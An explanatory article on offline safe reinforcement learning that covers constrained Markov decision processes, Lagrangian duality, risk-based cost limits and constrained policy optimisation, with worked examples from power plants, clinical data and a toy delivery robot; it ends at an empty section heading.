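# Offline safe reinforcement learning: safety budgets, feasible policies and limited data

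## The setting: learning from recorded data without further trials

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The resulting rule should perform a task well while keeping a separate measure of harm, such as collisions or excess pressure in a boiler, within a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions after observing their results. In the offline version, it has to find a better way of acting from existing logs, such as those of a hospital, a fleet of cars or a power station, without trying out any actions as it learns.

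### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses offline reinforcement learning to recommend combustion settings to the operators of four large coal-fired power plants in China. In this example, the *state*, s, is the condition of the plant at one moment, including temperatures, pressures, air and water flows, and the chemistry of the coal. An *action*, a, is an adjustment of valves and baffles. The plant then moves to a next state, s′. This *transition* is partly random, so it has a probability, T(s′ | s, a). Each step also earns a *reward*, r, a single number that scores it. Zhan and colleagues gave combustion efficiency a weight of 0.8 in the reward and the reduction of nitrogen-oxide emissions a weight of 0.2, because efficiency is the main concern of many plants.

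These parts, together with a distribution over starting states, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Much of the theory relies on this assumption, although real systems fit it loosely. For example, parts of a furnace are too hot for sensors to cover fully, and a patient's chart gives an incomplete view of the patient's physiology.

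A *policy*, π, is a rule for acting that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. For example, at a certain pressure reading, a policy might open a damper nine times in ten and otherwise leave it alone. To compare policies, we add up their rewards over time, usually counting later rewards for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read studies of this kind, explains that in medicine a factor near 1 emphasizes long-term outcomes such as survival, while a factor near 0 emphasizes quick physiological improvement.

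The *return* of a policy is its expected discounted total,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the average runs over starting states, the policy's own random choices and the random responses of the system. Some papers drop the discount and add up the rewards of an episode of fixed length.

A *value function* gives the same kind of total from a particular starting point. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a, whatever π would have chosen, and π takes over afterwards. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, Q has a recursive form:

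Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ],

with s′ drawn from the transition probabilities and a′ from the policy. The recursion is useful because it turns a long-run quantity into a check on single steps. A program can take one record of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, compare the two sides, and adjust its estimate of Q to bring them closer. A function that a program has fitted in this way, usually a neural network, is a *critic*. In the family of methods called actor-critic, the program alternates between improving the critic and shifting the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

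The *advantage* of an action is A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). If a state is worth 10 under the current policy and opening the damper there is worth 12, the advantage of opening it is 2.

One more quantity matters a good deal for what follows. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the discounted distribution of the states that a policy visits as

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s | π).

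The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Multiplying by π(a | s) gives the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. For example, with γ = 0.9, a plant that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1/0.1 = 10. A policy's return depends only on its occupancy measure and the rewards, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return.

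### Cost as a separate signal

In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a *cost*, c, as well as a reward. In DeepThermal the cost is positive when the plant's load, internal pressure or temperature fails to meet its requirement. Achiam and colleagues, working with simulated robots, assigned a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe state. Cost can also represent wear. In one simulated test, Zhan and colleagues used the amount of torque that a robot applied to its joints. The expected cost J_C(π) is the discounted total with c in place of r, and cost has its own value functions, critic and advantage, as reward does. The designer sets a budget κ and looks for the policy with the highest return among those with J_C(π) ≤ κ, which is a constrained problem with its own theory.

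A simpler way to include safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward and maximise r − w·c, with a hand-picked weight w. OpenAI explained why this tends to go wrong when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe learning. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. If the designer instead sets a limit on the collision rate, the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that limit.

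Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that release, that nobody can tell in advance what level of safety a given weight on a fixed penalty will produce. The results can be very sensitive to that weight. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but committed massive safety violations, while a weight of 5 kept violations low but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

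Sometimes no weight works, as a small example in *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows. The task is to choose an angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is 30°. Suppose the limit is replaced by a penalty, so that the task is to minimise cos x + w·sin x. For any w below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit. For any w above 1, it is at 0°, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. No choice of w leads to 30°. The robot's swing between weights of 1 and 5 looks similar, though the experiment does not establish that it has the same cause. In convex problems, such jumps do not occur and a correct weight exists, but someone still has to find it. In another of the paper's examples, which asked for a neural network with half its parameters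 removed, the search took seven full training runs.

Ramirez and colleagues also make an argument about accountability, which may be the more important one in practice. They argue that an outsider can check whether a stated limit is met, and that raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be the better tool when a quantity is only a preference, and that a limit met on the training data may be exceeded on new data, which is a large part of the offline problem.

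Even with a budget, the designer must still specify the right cost. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints only move the difficulty from a badly specified reward to a badly specified cost. They reply that people can teach a program costs by the same methods as rewards, and they conjecture that prohibitions should carry over between tasks more easily, since a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. Some hand-weighting also tends to return. DeepThermal adds its costs together, with weights from expert opinion, and puts one threshold on the sum, so better results on temperature can offset worse results on pressure.

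### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the usual, online form of reinforcement learning, the program tries out its latest policy, collects fresh experience and improves the policy with it, over and over. *Offline* means that this loop is open. The program receives a dataset of records, each of the form

(s, a, r, c, s′),

that is, a state, the action taken in it, the reward, the cost and the next state. It trains on these and nothing else, and the policy first meets the real system when training is over. Many "off-policy" methods also reuse old experience, but they normally go on gathering more. Levine and colleagues note that older papers say "batch" reinforcement learning for the offline case.

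The records are produced by a *behaviour policy*, π_β, which is often a mixture and often unknown. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem for data from "one or more (unknown) behavior policies". At the power stations, π_β was the habits of the operators on shift. Zhan and colleagues took one to two years of logs from each plant and left out older ones, because equipment wears and old patterns stop applying. The logs covered more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. After merging and resampling at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds, they had one to two million records, each with 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 action variables. For the research benchmarks in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead generated the records in simulators, using policies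 they had trained under various cost limits, and stored the cost as a separate entry.

One way to use such data is to copy π_β, which is called behavioural cloning. It treats each recorded action as the right answer for its state. It needs no reward or cost signal, but it reproduces the faults of whoever it copies, and small mistakes can lead it into situations that it has no example for. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) compares behavioural cloning with offline reinforcement learning on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds millions of examples of human driving. An offline reinforcement learning method produced a markedly more robust driving policy than the best imitation of the same drivers.

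### Danger in training and danger in deployment

Offline learning has the clearest appeal in medicine, because a program that learns by trial and error has to try bad treatments to find out that they are bad. No hospital could allow that outside a formal trial. Levine and colleagues rule out letting a partly trained policy treat patients, and suggest that learning from treatment histories may be the only viable option. At a power station, a faulty control policy could be disastrous, and the plant is too complex and has too few sensors for engineers to build an accurate simulator for training. Exploration in driving also puts other people at risk, and driving logs already exist.

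Learning from recorded data avoids danger only during training. The danger returns when someone uses the policy, and with less warning, because the policy has never acted before. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from the past decade. Three tested their policies in a prospective trial on people, two tested them in a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone. *ABC'S of AI* discusses a prominent study of septic shock, with more than 14,000 patients, which projected that deaths would have fallen substantially if its model had chosen when to start the drug vasopressin. This is an estimate, because doctors actually treated those patients differently.

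Such estimates can be badly off. Frost and colleagues trained insulin-dosing policies on logs from virtual diabetic patients and then tested the policies on other virtual patients. With the original logs, the two offline reinforcement learning methods beat the simulated clinician who had generated the data. The researchers then averaged the same logs into four-hour blocks, a common step in hospital research, and every policy trained on the averaged logs did worse than that clinician. Yet evaluation on the averaged logs predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The researchers concede that the simulator may exaggerate the effect, but the mechanism is ordinary. Averaging scrambled the order of cause and effect, and the error could not be detected by evaluating the policies on the same averaged logs.

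One safeguard is to require proof before deployment: in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a known level of confidence, that it improves on current practice. Another is to leave a person in charge, as DeepThermal does by displaying recommendations and letting operators make the adjustments. In tests of 60 to 90 minutes at one station, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%. The DeepThermal paper estimates that a half-percent gain saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year, and it reports safe operation at all four plants. Because experienced operators made the adjustments, this safety record is little evidence of how safe the policy would be without them.

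### Behaviour that nobody recorded

A policy that improves on π_β must act differently from it in at least one state. An *out-of-distribution action* is one that the data rarely or never contain in a given state, such as full airflow at low load in a plant that no operator ever ran that way. Such an action may lead to states that the data also lack. *Distribution shift* is the mismatch between the states and actions in the training data and those that occur when the policy is used. Any improvement requires some shift, so current formulations, such as that in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), limit how far π may depart from π_β in addition to setting a cost budget.

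The same gap makes it hard to check whether a policy meets the safety budget κ. J_C(π) is an average over the occupancy measure of π, but the dataset samples the states and actions that π_β visited. Where the two overlap, the data give direct evidence of whether π stays within κ. Elsewhere, the program has to estimate the cost of behaviour that may never have occurred. It may accept an unsafe policy if the estimate is too low, or reject a good one if it is too high.

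This is harder when operators are careful, because a well-run plant or ward produces few violations to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which the dataset has no unsafe transitions, or at most 100 alongside a far larger safe set. If every recorded cost is zero, a cost critic that returns zero for every state and action satisfies the recursion exactly at every record, since 0 = 0 + γ · 0. The critic then rates every policy as within budget, including one that would wreck the boiler, and the dataset contains nothing to correct that estimate.

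## Safety budgets as constraints: the constrained Markov decision process

We first consider a safety budget when no data are missing. Suppose we know the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, and can compute the return J(π) and expected cost J_C(π) of any policy π exactly. We still have to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost is within the budget.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a budget for each. With a single cost, the feasible policies form the set

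Π_C = { π : J_C(π) ≤ κ },

and the problem is to

maximise J(π) over all π in Π_C.

Achiam and colleagues formulate the problem with any number of costs, each with its own budget, and a feasible policy must stay within every budget. Separate budgets prevent a policy from making up for an excess in one cost by lowering another, which DeepThermal's single summed cost allowed.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 40, and the slow route earns 6 at an expected cost of 10. The budget is 25, so always taking the fast route exceeds it, while always taking the slow one is feasible but leaves 15 units unused. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 10 + 30p, which stays within the budget as long as p is at most 1/2. The best policy therefore takes each route half the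 time and earns an expected return of 8.

### A linear programme over occupancy measures

The robot makes only one decision, so its return and cost are straight-line functions of p. This need not hold for a sequence of decisions. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for turning right at two junctions in a row, and a left turn ends the trip with no reward. Ignoring discounting, "always right" returns 1 and "always left" returns 0. A policy halfway between them, which turns right with probability 1/2 at each junction, returns 1/4, which is less than their average of 1/2. The return is therefore not a concave function of the action probabilities, so the standard guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply when optimising over those probabilities.

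The remedy is to solve for the occupancy measure, written ρ(s, a), instead of the policy. In this notation,

J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)  and  J_C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ),

with both sums over all states and actions. The rewards and costs are fixed numbers, so return and expected cost are both linear in ρ.

Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, because a robot cannot spend time in a place without starting there or arriving there. For every state s′, the shares must satisfy the *flow constraint*

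Σ_a′ ρ(s′, a′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_s,a ρ(s, a) T(s′ | s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side is the share of time spent in s′. The right side adds up the starts in s′ and the discounted arrivals from all states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that works through the theory for finite problems, shows that the non-negative tables that satisfy these equations are exactly the occupancy measures of policies. The whole problem becomes:

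- maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) κ,
- the flow constraint for every state, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs and base an offline method on it. The factor 1 − γ converts a total budget into a per-step budget. With γ = 0.99, a total budget of 25 allows an average cost of 0.25 per step.

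The solution also yields a policy, since π(a | s) is the share ρ(s, a) divided by the total share of state s. In the two-junction example, averaging the occupancy measures of "always right" and "always left" gives the two turns equal shares at the first junction, so the recovered policy turns right there with probability 1/2. Only "always right" reaches the second junction, so the recovered policy always turns right there. Its expected return is 1/2, the average of the two original policies' returns of 1 and 0. The same construction replaces any policy, even one that remembers its whole history, with a memoryless policy of equal return and cost. This is why Achiam and colleagues can restrict their search to policies that depend only on the current state.

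The programme has one unknown for each state-action pair, so it suits problems with a modest number of states. A power station with a hundred or more continuous readings has too many states to list. The flow constraints also contain the transition probabilities T, which an offline learner does not know.

### Why the best policy may randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, one that picks a single action in each state, but a CMDP may not. The geometry of the linear programme shows why. Without a budget, the permitted occupancy measures form a many-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. The budget cuts this solid along a plane, making new corners partway along the old edges, between a deterministic policy that is over budget and one that is under it. In the robot's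 case, a single edge joins "always fast" to "always slow", and the budget of 25 cuts it in the middle.

Optimal policies need little of this randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, if a problem with M constraints is feasible, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, this policy randomises between two actions in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* similarly shows that, with K limits on long-run average cost, it is never necessary to randomise in more than K states.

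Banning randomisation can still reduce the return substantially. The robot's return falls from 8 to 6, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which the loss equals the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. The post also explains why engineers might want such a ban. If a driverless car chooses its actions at random, it is hard to explain its behaviour or hold anyone accountable for it. But a ban makes the problem harder to solve. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. If randomisation is allowed and there is one common discount factor, the same question reduces to whether a set of linear constraints has a solution.

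### A price on cost

The other classical approach puts a price λ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*, on each unit of cost above the budget. The *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − κ).

We can recover the original problem from L by first minimising L over λ for a fixed policy. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 gives the lowest value, J(π). If the policy is over budget, L falls without limit as λ grows. Maximising this lowest value over policies therefore picks the best feasible policy.

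The *dual problem* takes the two steps in the opposite order. We first maximise the Lagrangian over policies for each value of the multiplier λ, which gives d(λ), and then choose the λ that minimises d(λ). This is often easier because, for a fixed λ, the term λκ is a constant and the rest is the return under the modified reward r − λc, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. The outer problem has just one unknown per budget, and it is convex because d is the maximum of a family of straight lines in λ. A program can therefore search for λ by raising it when the policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty coefficient.

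For the robot, the Lagrangian is

L = 6 + 15λ + p (4 − 30λ).

When λ is below 4/30 (about 0.133), the last bracket is positive, so the best response is always to take the fast route, and d(λ) = 10 − 15λ. When λ is above 4/30, the best response is always to take the slow route, and d(λ) = 6 + 15λ. This gives d(0.1) = 8.5 and d(0.2) = 9. The two lines meet at λ = 4/30, where d reaches its minimum of 8. The two routes have equal penalised values there, since 10 − 40 × 4/30 and 6 − 10 × 4/30 are both about 4.67.

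The multiplier also measures how much the return increases per unit of extra budget when the budget is raised slightly. Raising the budget from 25 to 26 lets the robot increase its probability of taking the fast route by 1/30, which adds 4/30 to its expected return.

### When the two problems agree

In the robot example, the dual problem gives 8, the same as the constrained problem. The dual value is never lower than the best feasible return, because the bracket in the Lagrangian is zero or negative for the best feasible policy, so the penalty term cannot bring the Lagrangian below that policy's return. But the dual value may be higher, and the difference is the *duality gap*. If there is a gap, no Lagrange multiplier gives the penalized problem the same optimal value as the constrained problem.

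*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly within budget, meaning J_C(π) < κ. The second requirement, called *Slater's condition*, holds in the robot example because the slow route leaves a margin of 15.

Their proof considers how the best achievable return, P(κ), varies with the budget κ. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets, the result is also the occupancy measure of some policy, because the flow constraints are linear. That policy's cost is at most the average of the two budgets, and its return is the average of the two returns. The best return at the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, so P is concave. For the robot, P rises linearly from 6 at a budget of 10 to 10 at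 a budget of 40, then stays flat.

A concave curve never rises above a line that touches it from above. Draw such a line at the budget κ and call its slope λ*. Since no policy can earn more than P allows for its own cost, every policy satisfies

J(π) ≤ P(J_C(π)) ≤ P(κ) + λ* (J_C(π) − κ).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P(κ) for every π. So d(λ*) is at most P(κ), the best feasible return, and since it cannot be lower, the two are equal. Slater's condition ensures that κ is not at the left-hand end of the curve, where the line could be vertical and λ* infinite.

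The same argument gives a limit on the price. If a policy π† is strictly within budget, then

λ* ≤ (J* − J(π†)) / (κ − J_C(π†)),

where J* is the best feasible return. For the robot this is (8 − 6)/15, which is exactly the multiplier. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) relies on a bound of this kind, 2/φ for a margin of φ. Such a bound tells a designer how far to search for λ, and it is weak when the margin is thin.

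Averaging also explains why a CMDP has a workable penalty weight when the earlier problem of choosing an angle did not. That problem required a single angle. If a fair coin toss decides between 0° and 90°, the average sine is 0.5, which meets the limit, and the average cosine is 0.5, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.87 at 30°. The gap disappears only because the limit now applies to an average, and the half of the draws that give 90° still break it.

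Even when the duality gap is zero, an algorithm given the optimal multiplier can return the wrong policy. At λ = 4/30, every mixture of the robot's two routes has the same Lagrangian value of 8, so an algorithm that maximises r − λc may well return "always fast", at a cost of 40. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two constraints. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base, where it can never stay for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step divides the time into equal thirds, which is optimal. The optimal multipliers are both 1, but they make the weighted reward the same at every location, so every policy maximises it. With any other multipliers, the policies that maximise the weighted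 reward may neglect a region entirely.

During training, if a program alternates between adjusting λ and re-optimising the policy, the policy can keep jumping between extremes, such as all fast and all slow. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average of this behaviour meets the constraints and comes close to the best return, but the policy at the moment training stops may do neither. One could store all the policies and pick one at random for each trip, but this is impractical for large networks, and averaging the networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their behaviour. The researchers instead give λ to the policy as an extra input and keep updating λ during deployment, so that it tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the constraints. This works only if someone can measure the costs during deployment and can tolerate temporary violations.

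The theorem also assumes a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers probabilities known only to lie within a range, with a constraint that must hold in the worst case. It gives a counterexample with a positive duality gap, which shrinks to zero when the range narrows to a single value. The worst-case probabilities can differ between policies, so the argument from averaging occupancy measures no longer works. Limited data leave this sort of uncertainty, so the theorem does not guarantee a zero duality gap for offline methods that guard against the worst case.

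### What changes with neural networks

In practice, programs search only among the policies that a particular neural network can represent. Achiam and colleagues write this class as Π_θ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and look for the best policy in both Π_θ and Π_C. The restriction can reopen the duality gap, because the average of two occupancy measures may not belong to any policy in the class. In the robot example, an extreme case is a class that contains only deterministic policies. The best feasible return is then 6, but the dual value is still 8 because a pure route always attains the maximum in d(λ), which leaves a gap of 2.

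Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small for a sufficiently flexible class. Suppose that for every policy there is a network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. These small errors accumulate as the policy acts, but the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The dual value is then below the unrestricted optimum by no more than

(B_r + λ_ε B_c) · ε / (1 − γ),

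where B_r and B_c are the largest reward and cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, rewards and costs of at most 1, and a multiplier of 2, the bound is 3, on a scale where the highest conceivable return is 100. With ε = 0.1 it is 30, which is not much of a guarantee.

The assumption about flexibility is the practical weakness, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge. Many networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose the robot's fast route lies to the left and its slow route to the right. A single bell curve over steering angles cannot put half its weight on each route without also putting weight on the ground between them.

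The theorem also applies only to the best solution for each penalty weight, which training may not find. Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent could reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or by a longer, safe route, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact path-finding algorithm solved the inner problem at each penalty weight, the gap effectively vanished. When they replaced the algorithm with a single step of policy improvement, the gap shrank more slowly. When they made the policy treat groups of neighbouring squares as one, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. These results come from a grid small enough to solve exactly, which is not possible for most systems that need a neural network.

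### Limits of a budget on average cost

A CMDP may have no feasible policy. With one cost and a known model, this is easy to check by finding the lowest expected cost of any policy, ignoring the reward, and comparing it with κ. For the robot, the lowest expected cost is 10, so no policy can meet a budget of 5. The dual problem then has no minimum, since d(λ) = 6 − 5λ for large λ, and an algorithm that raises λ after every violation will raise it forever. Even when feasible policies exist, a restricted policy class may contain none of them.

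If the set is not empty, someone still has to choose the budget, and the theory helps only by showing how much reward each extra unit of budget adds. For the robot, any budget between 10 and 40 defines a sensible problem, and each extra unit adds 4/30 of reward. Whether that gain justifies the extra cost depends on what a unit of cost represents. Discounting complicates the choice because, with γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 uses about a twentieth as much of the budget as one at the start, although the damage may be just as bad. A designer who wants to limit the number of collisions in an episode should therefore set the budget on the undiscounted sum.

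The budget also averages over starting states, so a low expected cost from one state can offset a high expected cost from another. Suppose the robot starts half its trips at depot A, where it can choose its route, and half at depot B, where only the slow route is open. It can now take the fast route on every trip from A, because the overall expected cost is (40 + 10)/2 = 25. If the same budget applied to trips from A alone, the robot could take the fast route only half the time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best action probabilities depend on where the process is likely to start. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the remainder of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state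 has been reached. Limits on each realised sequence of events avoid this problem, and stricter formulations require safety from every state from which it is possible.

More seriously, a budget on average cost is only a weak limit on the cost of any single trip. If the fast route always costs exactly 40, the robot's optimal policy exceeds the budget of 25 on half of its trips. A policy that costs nothing on 999 trips and 25,000 on the thousandth also meets the budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds the budget, which is a *value-at-risk* constraint. The stricter *conditional value-at-risk* constraint requires the average cost of the worst runs, say the worst 5%, to stay within the budget.

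Suppose again that the two routes always cost exactly 40 and 10. Under a value-at-risk limit of 5%, the robot can take the fast route on 5% of trips, for a return of 6.2. Under conditional value-at-risk at the same level, it can do so on only 2.5%, because the worst 5% of trips must then be an even mix of both routes. Tangri and Calliess use a third, more cautious condition, based on the mean and variance of the cost, which would allow about 1.3%. Value-at-risk does not measure how far a run goes over the budget, so an overrun of 15 counts the same as one of 15,000. Conditional value-at-risk does include the size of the overrun.

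These constraints are harder to estimate than an average because the evidence comes from rare runs. At a level of 1%, a log of 200 trips contains about two of them. Tangri and Calliess find that direct estimates of both kinds of risk become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks, so they work with the mean and variance, which every run helps to estimate. Their method was the only one that reliably kept to the value-at-risk limit in all three of their test environments, where the program could collect fresh runs throughout training.

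## Constrained policy optimisation: keeping each update within the budget

A program that trains a neural-network policy usually starts from a poor one and improves it over hundreds of small updates. If it controls a real machine during training, the intermediate policies can do as much damage as the final one. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep all of these policies at or near the budget. At each update, the program runs its current policy π, then searches for a similar policy π′ that earns more reward and whose expected cost is at most κ. It therefore has to predict the cost of policies it has not yet run.

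### Predicting the cost of a new policy

The method starts from an exact identity, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C^π(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′.

The cost advantage A_C^π(s, a) is, on average, the cost of one step plus π's discounted expected cost from the next state, minus π's expected cost from the current state. When we add up the discounted advantages along a run of π′, the expected costs from the intermediate states cancel, leaving the run's total discounted cost minus π's expected cost from the same starting state.

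The average is over the states that π′ visits, and the program only has records of π. CPO therefore averages over the old policy's states, d^π, but keeps the new policy's actions. The result is the *surrogate cost*,

J_C(π) + E[ A_C^π(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from d^π and a from π′.

The program can estimate this from its records by weighting each recorded action by π′(a | s)/π(a | s).

Suppose a delivery robot enters a side street on 10% of its trips and speeds on 10% of its visits there, and each speeding visit has a cost of 100. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost per trip is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A new policy raises both probabilities to 20%, so its true cost is 4. The surrogate starts from the old cost of 1, adds 1 for the extra visits at the old rate of speeding, and adds 1 for the extra speeding at the old rate of visits, for a total of 3. With a budget of 3, the program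 would accept this policy even though its true cost is a third over budget. If both probabilities had risen only to 11%, the surrogate would be 1.20 and the true cost 1.21, so a change one tenth the size gives an error one hundredth the size.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error. The true cost J_C(π′) is at most the surrogate cost plus

2γ ε_C · D / (1 − γ)².

Here D is the *total variation distance* between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that π visits. In any one state, this distance is the share of probability that the new policy has moved from some actions to others. To find ε_C, we average the cost advantage over the new policy's actions in each state, then take the largest absolute value over all states. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) converts an average per step into a total. The other allows for the worst case, in which one different action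 puts the robot on a different path for the rest of the run. Earlier bounds used the largest distance in any state, but an average is more useful because the program can estimate it from samples.

### The trust-region update

The program could require the surrogate cost plus the error limit to stay within κ. Given exact estimates, every update from a feasible policy would then be feasible, and a solution would always exist because leaving the policy unchanged makes the error zero. But the steps would be tiny. With γ = 0.99, ε_C = 0.1 and a current cost 5 units below the budget, the new policy could move only about 0.25% of its probability on average, even if the surrogate predicted no rise in cost.

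CPO drops the error term and limits the size of the step instead:

- maximise E[ A^π(s, a) ], with s drawn from d^π and a from π′,
- subject to a surrogate cost of at most κ,
- and an average Kullback–Leibler divergence between π′ and π of at most δ.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* in a state is the average of log(π′(a | s)/π(a | s)) over the new policy's actions. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as they differ more. The policies within δ of the current policy form the *trust region*, in which the program relies on its surrogates. This idea comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 for problems without constraints. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which limits the average total variation distance to √(δ/2), or about 7%.

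This problem is still too hard to solve directly for a network with thousands of parameters θ, so CPO simplifies it around the current policy. Let x be the change in θ, g the gradient of the reward objective, b the gradient of the surrogate cost, and c the current cost minus the budget. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so the first term that matters is quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives. The problem becomes:

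- maximise gᵀx
- subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The second constraint is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the budget cuts it along a flat plane. The dual problem has just two unknowns, the price λ on cost and a second multiplier η on the size of the step, and its solution gives

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / η.

With one budget, a formula gives both multipliers. Inverting H would take too much computation for large networks, so the program computes H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with an iterative method called conjugate gradients.

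Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.02, g = (3, 4), b = (0, 10) and c = −1. A step can then have a length of at most 0.2. Without a budget, the best step is (0.12, 0.16), with a predicted gain of 1, but it would add 1.6 to the cost when only 1 unit is spare. With the budget, the best step is about (0.17, 0.10), which uses exactly the spare unit and has a predicted gain of about 0.92. The multiplier λ is about 0.23.

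This step may violate the original constraints because it is calculated from approximations of the surrogate cost and the KL divergence. A *backtracking line search* tries the full step, checks both quantities on the recorded samples, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. This does not test the new policy's true cost, which remains unknown until the policy runs.

Sometimes the current policy is so far over budget that no policy in the trust region meets the constraint. In the example, if c were 3, the second parameter would have to fall by 0.3, which is further than any permitted step. CPO then takes a recovery step, reducing the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows without considering the reward. Here the step is (0, −0.2), which removes 2 of the 3 units.

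Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin, which they call *cost shaping*. They trained a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task, and added this probability to the cost. The shaped cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost within budget does the same for the true cost. The shaped cost also begins to rise before the robot reaches the unsafe area, which gives the program a smoother signal than a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge.

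### What the worst-case bound is worth

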